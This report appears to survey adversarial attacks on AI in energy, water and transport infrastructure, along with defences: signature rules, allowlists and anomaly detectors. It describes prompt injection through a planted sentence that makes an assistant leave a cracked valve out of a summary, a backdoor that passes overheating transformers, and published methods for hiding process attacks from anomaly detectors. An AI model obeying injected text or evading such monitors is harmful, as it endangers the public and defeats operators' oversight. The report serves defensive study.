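# Novel adversarial attacks on AI-enabled public infrastructure, and how regulation affects resilience

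## What is AI-enabled public infrastructure, and how can it be attacked?

Public infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind services that most people use daily and almost nobody could supply alone. The United States counts 16 sectors of it as critical, including banking and telecommunications, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University. In energy, water and transport, computers control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and traffic lights. In this report, AI-enabled public infrastructure means systems in those three sectors that contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out line by line.

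Public infrastructure relies on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Substations and pumping stations use much the same control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator adjusts the process to reduce the difference. An operator, who may be many kilometres away, monitors the process on a screen and knows its state only from the sensor readings. A utility whose office network fails temporarily loses email and billing, but if its OT fails or acts on a false reading, the service itself can stop or become dangerous.

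### From the sensor to the office

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the equipment that touches the process up to the company's offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies the same levels to uses of AI. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, issued this guidance in December 2025. Following one pressure reading upward from a water main shows how the levels work.

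Level 0 consists of the gauge and every other sensor and actuator. These devices do not need to run models, but engineers train models elsewhere on the sensors' readings. Level 1 holds the local controllers, small computers that, for example, open a valve when pressure passes a set point. Some modern controllers also run a compact, already trained model that spots odd readings, balances loads or keeps the process in a known safe state. The reading then goes to level 2, the supervisory system and its screens, where a model may detect early signs of a failing pump and alert the operator. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes a database of past readings, called a historian. Models use these readings to predict when equipment will need maintenance, and some systems also recommend actions to the operator. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where a company may analyse OT and office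 data together to detect intruders, or use AI to speed up its paperwork.

CISA includes potential uses as well as established ones, so this shows where AI can be used rather than how widely it is used. The position of a learned component still matters because it affects how far its errors spread. At level 1, a wrong output can move a valve before anyone sees it. At level 3, a wrong forecast first reaches a maintenance planner, who may notice the error. A false reading at level 0 can feed into every model above it.

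These AI systems come in three broad kinds. A predictive model takes in measurements and returns a number or a label, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or "bearing likely to fail". A large language model takes in text and generates text, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An agent is software that calls a model, uses the output to choose and run a tool (such as a database query or a script), and passes the result back to the model for the next step. According to CISA, predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. The agencies also count some older automation as AI, including the fixed "ladder logic" that many controllers run. That logic was not learned from data, so most of the attacks described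 below do not apply to it.

### How widely operators use it

Several surveys of energy companies give a partial picture, though they come mostly from consultancies, which have services to sell. T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press summary of a Deloitte survey, reports that every utility surveyed was piloting or deploying traditional AI and 68 per cent were piloting or deploying generative AI, which produces text or images. These figures count a trial at one substation the same as a system that runs the whole network. The shares are lower for particular tasks. In the survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62 per cent of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53 per cent use it for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring.

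Estimates of AI use among energy companies depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a Berkeley Research Group survey of 100 energy executives, about 40 per cent of the companies used AI in core operations, but 95 per cent of the executives had implemented AI to a large or moderate extent, according to ColoradoBiz's *40% of energy companies using AI, BRG report finds* (2026). Among all EU businesses with at least ten employees, about 20 per cent used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Energy companies appear to be well ahead, though part of the gap probably reflects company size, because Eurostat's average includes many small firms.

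Few operators seem to have given AI direct control of their systems. Verdantix's *Market Insight* describes AI adoption in grid operations as accelerating in forecasting, planning and asset monitoring, but still limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulation and operational risk. Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative brought together about 70 executives and engineers from utilities, technology companies and grid operators to discuss topics including how to move from pilots to company-wide use.

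Language models arrived later, and mostly in the layers above the control equipment. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues reviewed US government reports and research literature and found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. Deloitte's figure of 68 per cent is consistent with this, because it covers whole companies and may largely reflect office use. None of these figures counts agents separately, and all the sector surveys cover energy. For water, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term AI uses in their sources, in either OT or office systems, but the government documents they had were old and thin on detail, so this is only weak evidence about whether waterworks use AI.

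Surveys may also undercount AI use. CISA points out that some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a manager who never decided to adopt AI may own a good deal of it.

### Five ways to attack a learned component

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the reference catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and how much they know. The goal may be to make the system unusable, make it produce wrong outputs or extract information from it. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model completely, whereas in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

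**Evasion** changes a finished model's input at the time of use so that the output is wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. In one classic formulation, the attacker starts from an input *x*, wants the model *f* to return some chosen class *t*, and looks for the smallest change δ that achieves this:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. A white-box attacker can calculate how each part of the input affects the output and adjust the input to match. A black-box attacker can estimate these effects by querying the system, typically fewer than 1,000 times in recent work, or can build a substitute model and design the change on that, since the same change often works on the original system too. In the standard infrastructure example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to misread them.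 Vassilev and colleagues list this experiment among attacks that work in the physical world.

**Poisoning** corrupts the data or documents that a model learns from or consults. Industrial plants can be vulnerable because operators often retrain their attack detectors on new operating data as pumps wear and processes change. An attacker who can influence that data during retraining can imitate the signals that a compromised sensor would later produce. The detector then learns to treat those signals as normal and raises no alarm during the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe this scheme, drawing on published research on industrial control systems.

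A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually plant it by poisoning the training data, for instance by adding a small patch to some images and labelling them falsely. In a hypothetical attack on the power grid, a fault-detection model would grade transformers correctly except when a particular pattern appeared in the readings, when it would pass an overheating transformer as healthy. General poisoning tends to cause a noticeable drop in accuracy, but a backdoored model can pass an ordinary acceptance test because the test data do not contain the trigger. An attack that relies on a poisoned dataset is demanding because the attacker must control both the training data and the later input. A dishonest supplier of the model would already control the training, which is the harder part.

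**Model extraction** uses repeated queries to learn a model's structure or parameters. Attackers can't recover an exact copy, and even a functionally equivalent one takes too much computation in general, but researchers have extracted working copies of simpler models from commercial online services. If a utility buys demand forecasts from a cloud service, another customer could query the service to build a copy that gives similar forecasts, then search the copy for inputs that produce bad ones. Vassilev and colleagues treat extraction mainly as a step toward other attacks, since it turns a black-box attack into something close to a white-box one.

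In **prompt injection**, an attacker adds text to a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction. This works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with no reliable marker separating them. The text may come from the user, or from a third party who plants it in a document, email or web page, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, if an assistant summarised contractors' inspection reports for a water company, a sentence hidden in one report could cause it to leave a cracked valve out of the summary. Researchers have shown that injected text can make a system suppress sources or summarise them falsely.

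### Why these are not ordinary software flaws

A conventional software flaw is a mistake in the code, such as a missing input check, that attackers can exploit until the vendor patches it. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, contrasts these flaws with attacks on AI, which exploit the way models learn. A model learns patterns from a finite set of examples, but an attacker can invent unlimited variations. Someone can exploit that gap by putting tape on a stop sign, without a password or a computer.

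Attackers can evade an AI system in a public place without breaking in, but some other attacks still require access. Someone who wants to falsify a pressure reading inside a water works has to reach the sensor or the network. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Where anyone can supply the input, the attacker may not need much skill. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The makers of these examples had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

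The claim about patches has held up better. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Published defences against evasion have a poor record. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team bypassed 13 defences. Vassilev and colleagues single out three approaches that have proved more durable. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, and can guarantee that small enough changes will not alter that answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within set limits can alter the output, but it does not yet scale to large models. All three reduce accuracy, increase computing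 time or do both. Operators can therefore lower the risk, but they cannot remove it with a patch.

AI-enabled systems are also still vulnerable to conventional cyberattacks. Their learned components run on ordinary computers, and an intruder with an administrator's stolen password has little need for adversarial examples. CISA stresses that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to these components.

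### Attacks that use AI, and attacks that are novel

Crichton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI risk to infrastructure: weaknesses and failures in the AI that operators deploy, and the malicious use of AI against operators. An attacker might use a language model to map a utility's network, find a way in or make an intrusion harder to detect, and even a plant that uses no AI could be a target. The two risks need different defences, since better network security helps against AI-assisted intrusions but not against stickers placed on a sign to mislead an AI system. Because capable groups already target infrastructure without AI, participants in the workshop were mostly concerned that AI would make existing kinds of attack more severe or make new kinds possible.

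Attackers can use AI to attack another AI system. Researchers already use one language model to generate prompts that break the restrictions on another, with a third model judging the results, and no human has to refine the attempts. Such attacks are relevant to this report when the target is an AI system used in public infrastructure.

A novel attack is one of a kind that the defender's rules, training data or tests did not include, so whether an attack is novel depends on the defender. Road-sign stickers are familiar to researchers but novel to a road authority that has never tested for them. Vassilev and colleagues judge a defence partly by how it copes with attacks that its designers did not foresee, and they want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. That takes time and many do it half-heartedly, so a series of defences have looked strong until somebody tried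 a different attack. Lawmakers have a similar problem, since a statute can name only the protective measures that its drafters know about.

### Terms for judging a defence

Engineers and regulators often judge a defence by its precision, recall and false-positive rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm.

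A detector can have a low false-positive rate and high recall but still have low precision. In a hypothetical control network with a million harmless events and ten attacks a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent would catch eight attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms. Its precision would be below 1 per cent, meaning that more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, lead to further human error and can shut equipment down unnecessarily.

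Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone manipulates its inputs. Resilience is the ability of the whole service to continue or recover during and after an attack. A utility can have one without the other. For example, a water utility with an easily fooled detector is still resilient if its staff notice that the readings make no sense and can run the pumps by hand. CISA cautions that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill.

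## Why do precise security rules miss new attacks?

A signature rule describes network traffic that its author associates with a particular attack, and a monitoring program raises an alarm when traffic matches the description. According to the review *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), these programs remain among the most widely deployed network security tools. They work well against attacks that resemble those the rule's author has seen, but much worse against new kinds of attack. An operator who judges the programs only by the quality of their alarms cannot detect this weakness.

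### How a signature rule works

Snort and Suricata, two common monitoring programs, use almost the same rule format. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) divides such a rule into a header and options. The header gives the action to take (raise an alarm, drop the message or record it) and the protocol, addresses and ports that the rule covers. The options give the pattern to match, such as a string of characters in a certain part of the message, and notes for the analyst who reads the alarm.

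Someone writing a security rule has to choose a pattern narrow enough to leave harmless traffic alone but wide enough to cover variations on the attack. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) gives the example of a rule for a flaw in a web login page, which matches the page's address followed immediately by the name of one parameter. If an attacker puts a harmless parameter between the two, the attack still works but the rule no longer matches. Checking for the address and the parameter separately would cover both versions.

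Wider rules often raise more false alarms. Teuwen and Zambon compared 182 rules in six groups, with the rules in each group aimed at similar threats. In three groups, rules that matched a whole family of attacks raised significantly more unnecessary alarms than narrower rules did. There was no significant difference in the other three. One wide rule in their data matches the name that a popular programming tool sends when it contacts a website. Some malware uses that tool, but so do ordinary applications, and every request from those applications raises an alarm.

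### Why operators prefer few false alarms

Attacks on any one utility are rare, so most of what a loose rule flags will be harmless. In operational technology, false alarms can also do damage. They can lead to the unnecessary shutdowns that CISA warns about, and a rule that blocks traffic instead of reporting it could cut off a controller in the middle of a process.

Staff time is limited too. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed a small site with one security officer who also had other duties. Nobody had tested how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He concluded that most would lose all faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He also recalled old advice that an intruder facing a burglar alarm should strike during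 normal working hours, because guards who hear many false alarms then are less likely to react to a real one.

Vermeer and colleagues studied the rules used by a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. The roughly 130,000 rules raised more than 62 million alarms, mostly between 2009 and 2018. Analysts judged 1.2 per cent of the alarms worth investigating, and only 0.3 per cent turned out to involve significant risk. Most of the seven staff members interviewed considered a flood of false alarms the worst thing that could happen in their work. One described the ideal rule as "extremely specific for a specific type of malware", with as few false alarms as possible.

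In the company's records, rules that had led to at least one false investigation later received an average of 1.38 changes to their matching conditions, compared with 0.45 for rules that had led only to genuine incidents. Across all the rules, one of the two main reasons for such changes was to make a rule more specific. False alarms waste staff time and leave a record, whereas a missed attack leaves no alarm to review and may never be discovered. Staff who respond sensibly to the problems they can see will therefore tend to make their rules narrower over time.

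The company's data come from computer networks in general, so applying them to pumping stations and substations is an inference. It seems reasonable because a needless shutdown usually costs a utility more than a needless investigation costs an office.

Operators can sometimes reduce false alarms without losing much coverage. At a commercial security centre, Teuwen and Zambon had an experienced analyst rewrite a set of noisy rules, for example by limiting repeated alarms and by checking the server's reply to see whether an attack had worked. Over 27 days, the rewritten rules raised 98 per cent fewer alarms than the originals. On a standard set of test traffic, they detected the same successful attacks but missed some failed attempts that the originals had flagged. A utility may want to know about failed attempts because the next one could succeed.

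### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Precision and recall use three counts. True positives (TP) are attacks that raise an alarm, false positives (FP) are harmless events that raise an alarm, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that raise no alarm.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a utility's network produces 1,000,000 events in a day and 10 of them are attacks, 8 of known kinds and 2 new. Its signature rules catch 7 of the known attacks and raise 1 false alarm. The table compares these results with those for a day on which new attacks rise to 20, and with those of a broad detector that has the same 0.1 per cent false-positive rate as the one in the previous section but a recall of 90 per cent.

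| Case | Attacks | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rules, 2 new attacks | 10 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Signature rules, 20 new attacks | 28 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 25% |
| Broad detector, 2 new attacks | 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% | 90% |

The rules catch none of the new attacks in either of the first two cases. When new attacks rise from 2 to 20, recall falls from 70 to 25 per cent, but precision does not change because its formula does not include missed attacks. An operator who reviews alarms sees the same seven attacks and one false alarm in both cases.

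Operators can calculate precision from their own alarm records, but to calculate recall they have to know about the attacks they missed. The security centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied believed, from its contact with customers, that it had missed no incidents within the scope of its monitoring. That may be the best evidence a monitoring service normally has, but customers cannot report intrusions they haven't noticed. Operators can estimate recall by staging attacks on their own systems, but the estimate covers only the kinds of attack they thought to stage.

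The broad detector catches two more attacks than the rules, but if each of its alarms took ten minutes to check, the utility would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to check one day's alarms. A missed attack on a large substation might cost enough to justify paying them, but if Axelsson is right about operators, the staff would stop taking the alarms seriously long before they had checked them all.

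Axelsson used Bayes' theorem to show why this problem is so hard to avoid. If *I* is an intrusion and *A* is an alarm, then the probability that an alarm is real is:

P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A*|not *I*)]

Here, P(*I*|*A*) is precision, P(*A*|*I*) is recall and P(*A*|not *I*) is the false-positive rate. P(*I*) is the base rate, the share of all events that belong to an attack. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. Axelsson assumed a site that each day has 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions affecting ten records each, for a base rate of 0.00002.

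At that base rate, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 66 per cent. If recall drops to 70 per cent, precision falls only to 58 per cent. But if recall stays perfect and the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 per cent. The false-positive rate matters far more than recall because almost every event is harmless. The broad detector in the table would need a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million to reach 50 per cent precision, which is less than a hundredth of its current rate.

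These figures depend on assumptions about one small site in 2000. A network with fewer harmless events per attack would get better precision from the same detector. Axelsson expected the number of harmless events per attack to rise, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to grow as quickly.

The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm look reassuring. On the day with 20 new attacks, the rules raise no alarm for 999,992 events, of which 21 are attacks. More than 99.99 per cent of the events without an alarm are therefore harmless, even though the rules miss three-quarters of the attacks that day. A detector that never raised an alarm would score almost as well on this measure.

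### Tests on attacks newer than the rules

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, found that signature systems can detect some unknown attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection* lists an inability to do so among their weaknesses, a common claim that Holm found too strong. He ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. 183 attacks were newer than the rules, and 173 were old enough that the rule writers could have known about them. Snort detected an average of 17 per cent of the newer attacks and 54 per cent of the older ones. Holm lowered his conservative estimate for newer attacks to 8.2 per cent after examining how the rules had caught them, how easily those rules raised false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them.

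Old rules can catch new attacks because attackers reuse methods. Esler (2013), who worked for the company behind Snort's official rules, reported in a mailing-list post, *Zero day attack protection*, that its rule writers "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability. He had an interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports the general point. Teuwen and Zambon describe a rule, not updated since 2014, for web addresses generated by the Zeus malware family. Years later, it detected a different infection that generated addresses in a similar way.

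The worked example therefore simplifies when it assumes that the rules catch no new attacks, but precision is no better a guide under a more generous assumption. If the rules caught 3 of the 20 new attacks, close to Holm's 17 per cent, they would catch 10 attacks in total and still raise 1 false alarm. Precision would rise from 87.5 to 91 per cent, so an operator watching precision would think that the rules had improved, even though recall had fallen from 70 to 36 per cent.

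Holm tested only one program with one rule set, more than ten years ago. Also, an attack that is newer than a rule set is not always a new kind of attack. Newer studies approach the question differently.

In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) studied 60 participants, mostly master's students, who wrote 3,146 valid Suricata rules in two-hour workshops. After a warm-up, participants worked on three scenarios: a web server leaking its settings, a malware download that followed a spam email, and a remote-control program communicating with its operator. They could test each rule on a few traffic samples, which the researchers had chosen from older or more common systems. The researchers also scored the rules on hidden samples that were newer or more complex. In the web-server scenario, participants could see one sample of a successful leak, and the researchers held back 23 others.

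Across all the tests, the participants' rules averaged 0.84 for precision and 0.59 for recall. In the malware-download scenario, precision was 0.96 but recall was only 0.37. Participants usually achieved high precision early on, partly because the scoring gave a precision of 1 to any rule that raised no alarms. Once their rules had passed the visible tests, most participants did not consistently improve their results on the hidden ones. Experience made no significant difference among the 60 participants. Three professionals, assessed separately, reached a recall of 0.65. The published rules that the researchers checked reached a recall of 0.67 in the remote-control scenario and 0.25 in the malware-download scenario.

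This is good evidence that people find it hard to write rules that extend beyond the samples they have seen. The hidden samples were only variants of a known attack, so a new kind of attack would probably be harder still. However, professionals usually have more than two hours, and a real monitoring centre combines many rules, so one rule's low recall does not mean the whole set has low recall.

Frequent rule updates help fill the gaps. Of the 42 incidents in Teuwen and Zambon's data, 4 triggered only rules that were between one and seven days old. A site that installed new rules a month late would have had no alarm for those four. The security centre updated its rules daily, which may be difficult in a plant that runs continuously. Another 10 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, so an operator who deletes old rules to reduce noise may also lose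 useful ones.

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reports that Suricata, running 50,010 current community rules, raised no alarms on a replay of traffic from a 2011 botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is weak evidence about new attacks because the botnet was about 15 years old. The rule writers had either retired a rule that once covered it or never written one, and the test cannot show which. The paper also promotes a competing detector.

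Neither of the 2026 studies repeats Holm's comparison between attacks that are older than a rule set and attacks that are newer. Both use ordinary computer traffic, and neither tests an attack on a learned component in an industrial plant. The studies show how signature rules lose coverage, but their results can't be used as detection rates for the attacks in this report.

### How a harmful input can pass every check

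A rule can test only the properties its author thought to include. For a measurement, these are typically source, format and range. Consider a hypothetical water company whose model forecasts tomorrow's demand from 24 hourly temperature readings. Its rules accept any reading that comes from the company's weather station, uses the right message format and lies between −20 and 45 °C. Suppose one extra degree in any reading raises the forecast by 0.2 per cent, and these effects add up. An attacker who controls the station's feed can raise the forecast by 4.8 per cent by adding one degree to all 24 readings, and the rules will accept them as long as none exceeds 45 °C.

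Every reading still passes. A further rule against sudden jumps would not help, because the differences between hourly readings stay the same. The company could compare its station with a nearby one, but two untampered thermometers can easily differ by a degree.

In the notation of the previous section, an attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*. The company's rules also require *x* + δ to be in *R*, the set of inputs that pass every check. *R* must be large enough to include heatwaves, cold snaps and every ordinary day, so it also includes a vast number of combinations that the model has never processed, some of which will probably produce bad forecasts. An attacker who knows the rules can search only within *R*. Extra rules shrink *R*, but they may leave the harmful inputs inside it unless whoever writes them also studies how the model responds.

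Some attacks give a network rule even less to match. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019) points out that certain network attacks don't use a message's contents, so a program that inspects only the contents may miss them. When someone puts stickers on a road sign, the camera sends a genuine picture in the correct format, and no malicious traffic crosses the network.

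Text is harder to check than numbers because it has no simple range of acceptable values. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant consults manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts the advice because it looks consistent with normal procedure. A rule could miss this attack if it checked only that the document came from an approved source, the recommendation took its usual form and the operator had the authority to act.

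### Rules that list what is allowed

Defenders can stop some attacks they did not foresee. An allowlist blocks every program, connection or command that it does not name. If a pump controller accepts commands from only one workstation, an intruder elsewhere on the network cannot simply send it commands, even after breaking in by a new method. Network separation applies the same idea to groups of machines by removing the connections they do not need. A physical interlock limits the process itself. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what any computer calculates.

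Rules miss new attacks mainly when they list what is forbidden. Allowlists, which list what is permitted, can block some attacks that nobody has seen before. They suit traditional operational technology (OT), where the same few machines may exchange the same few kinds of message for years, so an engineer can list the permitted traffic much more easily than in an office. They work best when an attack requires something the plant never does, such as running an unknown program on a controller or connecting to it from the internet.

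An allowlist fails when an attack uses only what the list permits. The water company's checks on source, format and range were a kind of allowlist, and the false temperatures passed them all. A controller may also have good reason to allow both "open valve" and "close valve", but rapidly alternating them can send a damaging pressure surge down a pipe. An engineer can limit how fast the valve moves, but must first anticipate the danger.

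An allowlist also does nothing when a system fails to take a necessary action. If a backdoored model labels an overheating transformer as healthy, the allowlist has no forbidden command to block. A separate temperature switch with its own sensor can still disconnect the transformer. If the switch and the model share a sensor, an attacker who falsifies its reading can defeat both.

Newer kinds of AI make a short list harder to maintain. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators traditionally secured infrastructure by assuming that its systems behaved within known bounds, ran on separate networks and followed stable procedures, and that general-purpose AI undermines all three assumptions. For example, an AI assistant that reads suppliers' notices needs a connection to receive them. The operator can list the approved suppliers but not every acceptable sentence they might write.

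Allowlists also cause false alarms, because they block any legitimate action that their author forgot to include. During a storm, a control-room crew may need to switch equipment in an order that nobody has used before, and the list will block them if it omits that order. After one such lockout, the operator has good reason to lengthen the list, but every addition gives attackers more actions they can use. Restrictive lists are therefore easiest to keep where the permitted actions rarely change, even in an emergency.

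The approach is most promising when the operator applies it to what a model can do as well as what it can receive. Thapa and colleagues call this "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes and human approval for certain actions. Their work is a qualitative synthesis of published sources, so the case for this design rests more on reasoning than on trials.

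Suppose a water company lets a model adjust the pressure in a district, but a separate controller keeps the pressure between 3 and 5 bar. An attacker who completely fools the model can still choose only a pressure within that band, so engineers can work out the worst case without knowing how the attack works. This works only if the controller has its own pressure sensor and the attacker can't change its limits. A narrow band leaves the model little room to save energy, but a wide one might let an attacker hold the pressure at 3 bar when firefighters need 5. Human approval is a weaker limit, because the operator in the grid scenario could have refused the unsafe switching action but approved it.

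## Can a detector that learns normal behaviour catch what the rules miss?

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when activity departs from a model of normal behaviour, so nobody has to describe the attack in advance. In a water plant, the model can learn from the physical process. An attack that overfills a tank changes the water level, whether the intruder broke in by an old method or a new one. Such detectors catch attacks that no rule describes, but they do much worse when the attacker also falsifies the readings they rely on.

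### How the detector works

Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that typically compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. Engineers train it only on readings from normal operation, which it learns to rebuild accurately because they follow patterns. For instance, when a pump runs, flow rises and the tank it feeds fills. If an intruder stops the pump but the controller still reports it as running, the network will probably rebuild a flow close to the usual one, and the gap between that and the measured flow reveals the attack.

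Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, set out the calculation. At each moment the detector receives *n* readings *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and the autoencoder returns its own version of each, written *x̂ᵢ*. The detector then averages the squared differences:

ε = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

The detector raises an alarm if the error ε exceeds a threshold θ. In the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked, θ was set so that 99.5 per cent of the errors on the training data fell below it. If normal operation exceeded θ at the same rate, a plant that reports every second would have 432 false alarms a day. The detector therefore compares θ with the average of ε over a window, such as 60 seconds. A longer window removes more false alarms, but it can also hide a short attack.

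Other detectors predict the next reading from recent ones and measure the prediction error in much the same way. Both designs suit utilities, which have years of normal data but can hardly collect examples of attacks without risking their equipment.

### The test data

Researchers rarely have recordings of attacks on a working utility, so many of them use the same three datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Channels | Normal operation | Attacks |
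|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small working treatment plant | 51 | 7 days | 36 over 4 days |
| WADI | Small working distribution network | about 125 | 14 days | 15 over 2 days |
| BATADAL | Simulated town network | 43 | 365 days | 14 |

SWaT and WADI come from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT is a room-sized system that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. WADI has raised reservoirs and consumer tanks. Both record data every second, whereas the original BATADAL data, made for a competition, are hourly.

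Without any description of the attacks, the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked had a recall of 0.68, a precision of 0.77 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on WADI. The precision is this high partly because attacks are common in the test data. *Beyond Sharing* (2023) reports that they account for about 6 per cent of WADI's test readings and 12 per cent of SWaT's. If only one reading in 10,000 belonged to an attack, the same detector's precision would be below 1 per cent, by the base-rate calculation in the previous section.

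### Hiding an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues assumed that an intruder was already disturbing the process and controlled some of the messages between the local controllers and the supervisory system. The intruder could then send the detector false readings while the process stayed in a dangerous state. This is an evasion attack, which the researchers called a concealment attack.

They compared three attack methods. In a replay attack, the intruder sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker, who knows the model and its threshold, repeatedly adjusts whichever reading contributes most to the error. A black-box attacker knows only the general type of detector the plant uses, and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data to turn suspicious readings into ordinary-looking ones.

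When the attacker could change every reading, replay cut recall on BATADAL from 0.60 to 0, and the white-box and black-box attacks each cut it to 0.14. On WADI, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.07 under replay and the white-box attack, and to 0.31 under the black-box attack.

Few intruders would control every sensor. In one series of tests on BATADAL, replay worked only if it covered at least 40 of the 43 readings. With fewer, the replayed readings conflicted with the live ones, and the detector raised more alarms than if the attacker had hidden nothing. The white-box attack needed far fewer readings, reducing recall to 0.12 by altering 4 of the 82 used from WADI.

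The researchers also tried the attacks live on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the researchers left the readings alone, and none of the five when they altered the readings to conceal the manipulations. It raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation. At that rate an operator would see about seven a day, though seven hours is a short trial.

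*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four detectors that do not use deep learning. The attacker knew neither the physics of the plant nor the alarm threshold, and replaced readings with a constant average, random noise or a replay of earlier readings. The table gives recall before and after the readings were replaced.

| Detector | Original | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
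| PASAD, which learns the rhythm of one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules mined automatically from normal data | 0.47 | below 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Statistical forecast of one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | below 0.01 |
| Classifier comparing three sensors at two times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The mined rules missed false data that froze every reading in the plant at its average, though this would look absurd to a person. They missed it because many of them apply only when something changes, such as a valve opening, and nothing in the false data changed. Noise raised alarms in two of the detectors, but an adjusted version of the noise cut recall to about 0.05 in both.

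The fourth detector resisted every attack except a replay of all three of its sensors. This example is small and uses simulated data, and a real plant has many more sensors to compare. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the other detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the mined rules' original results on SWaT or WADI. Their figures for those two detectors may therefore differ from what the original versions would have produced.

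### What newer work adds

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the weakness and helps to explain it. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, start from the fact that a detector reacts strongly to some combinations of changes and barely to others. They measure how little an attacker needs to reveal. Let *b* be the attacker's change to the sensors under their control, *u* · *b* the harm it does and *Jb* the detector's response, for small changes. In simplified form, their measure is:

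Γ = min ‖*Jb*‖ subject to *u* · *b* = 1

If Γ is zero, the attacker can begin to do harm without changing the detector's output at all. The team used data from a 17-channel hydraulic test rig, where models judged the condition of parts such as a pump and a cooler. One detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel, with a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. But it had such a blind spot in 64.7 per cent of the cases examined. Each case paired a group of one to four channels with a condition that an attacker might want to misreport.

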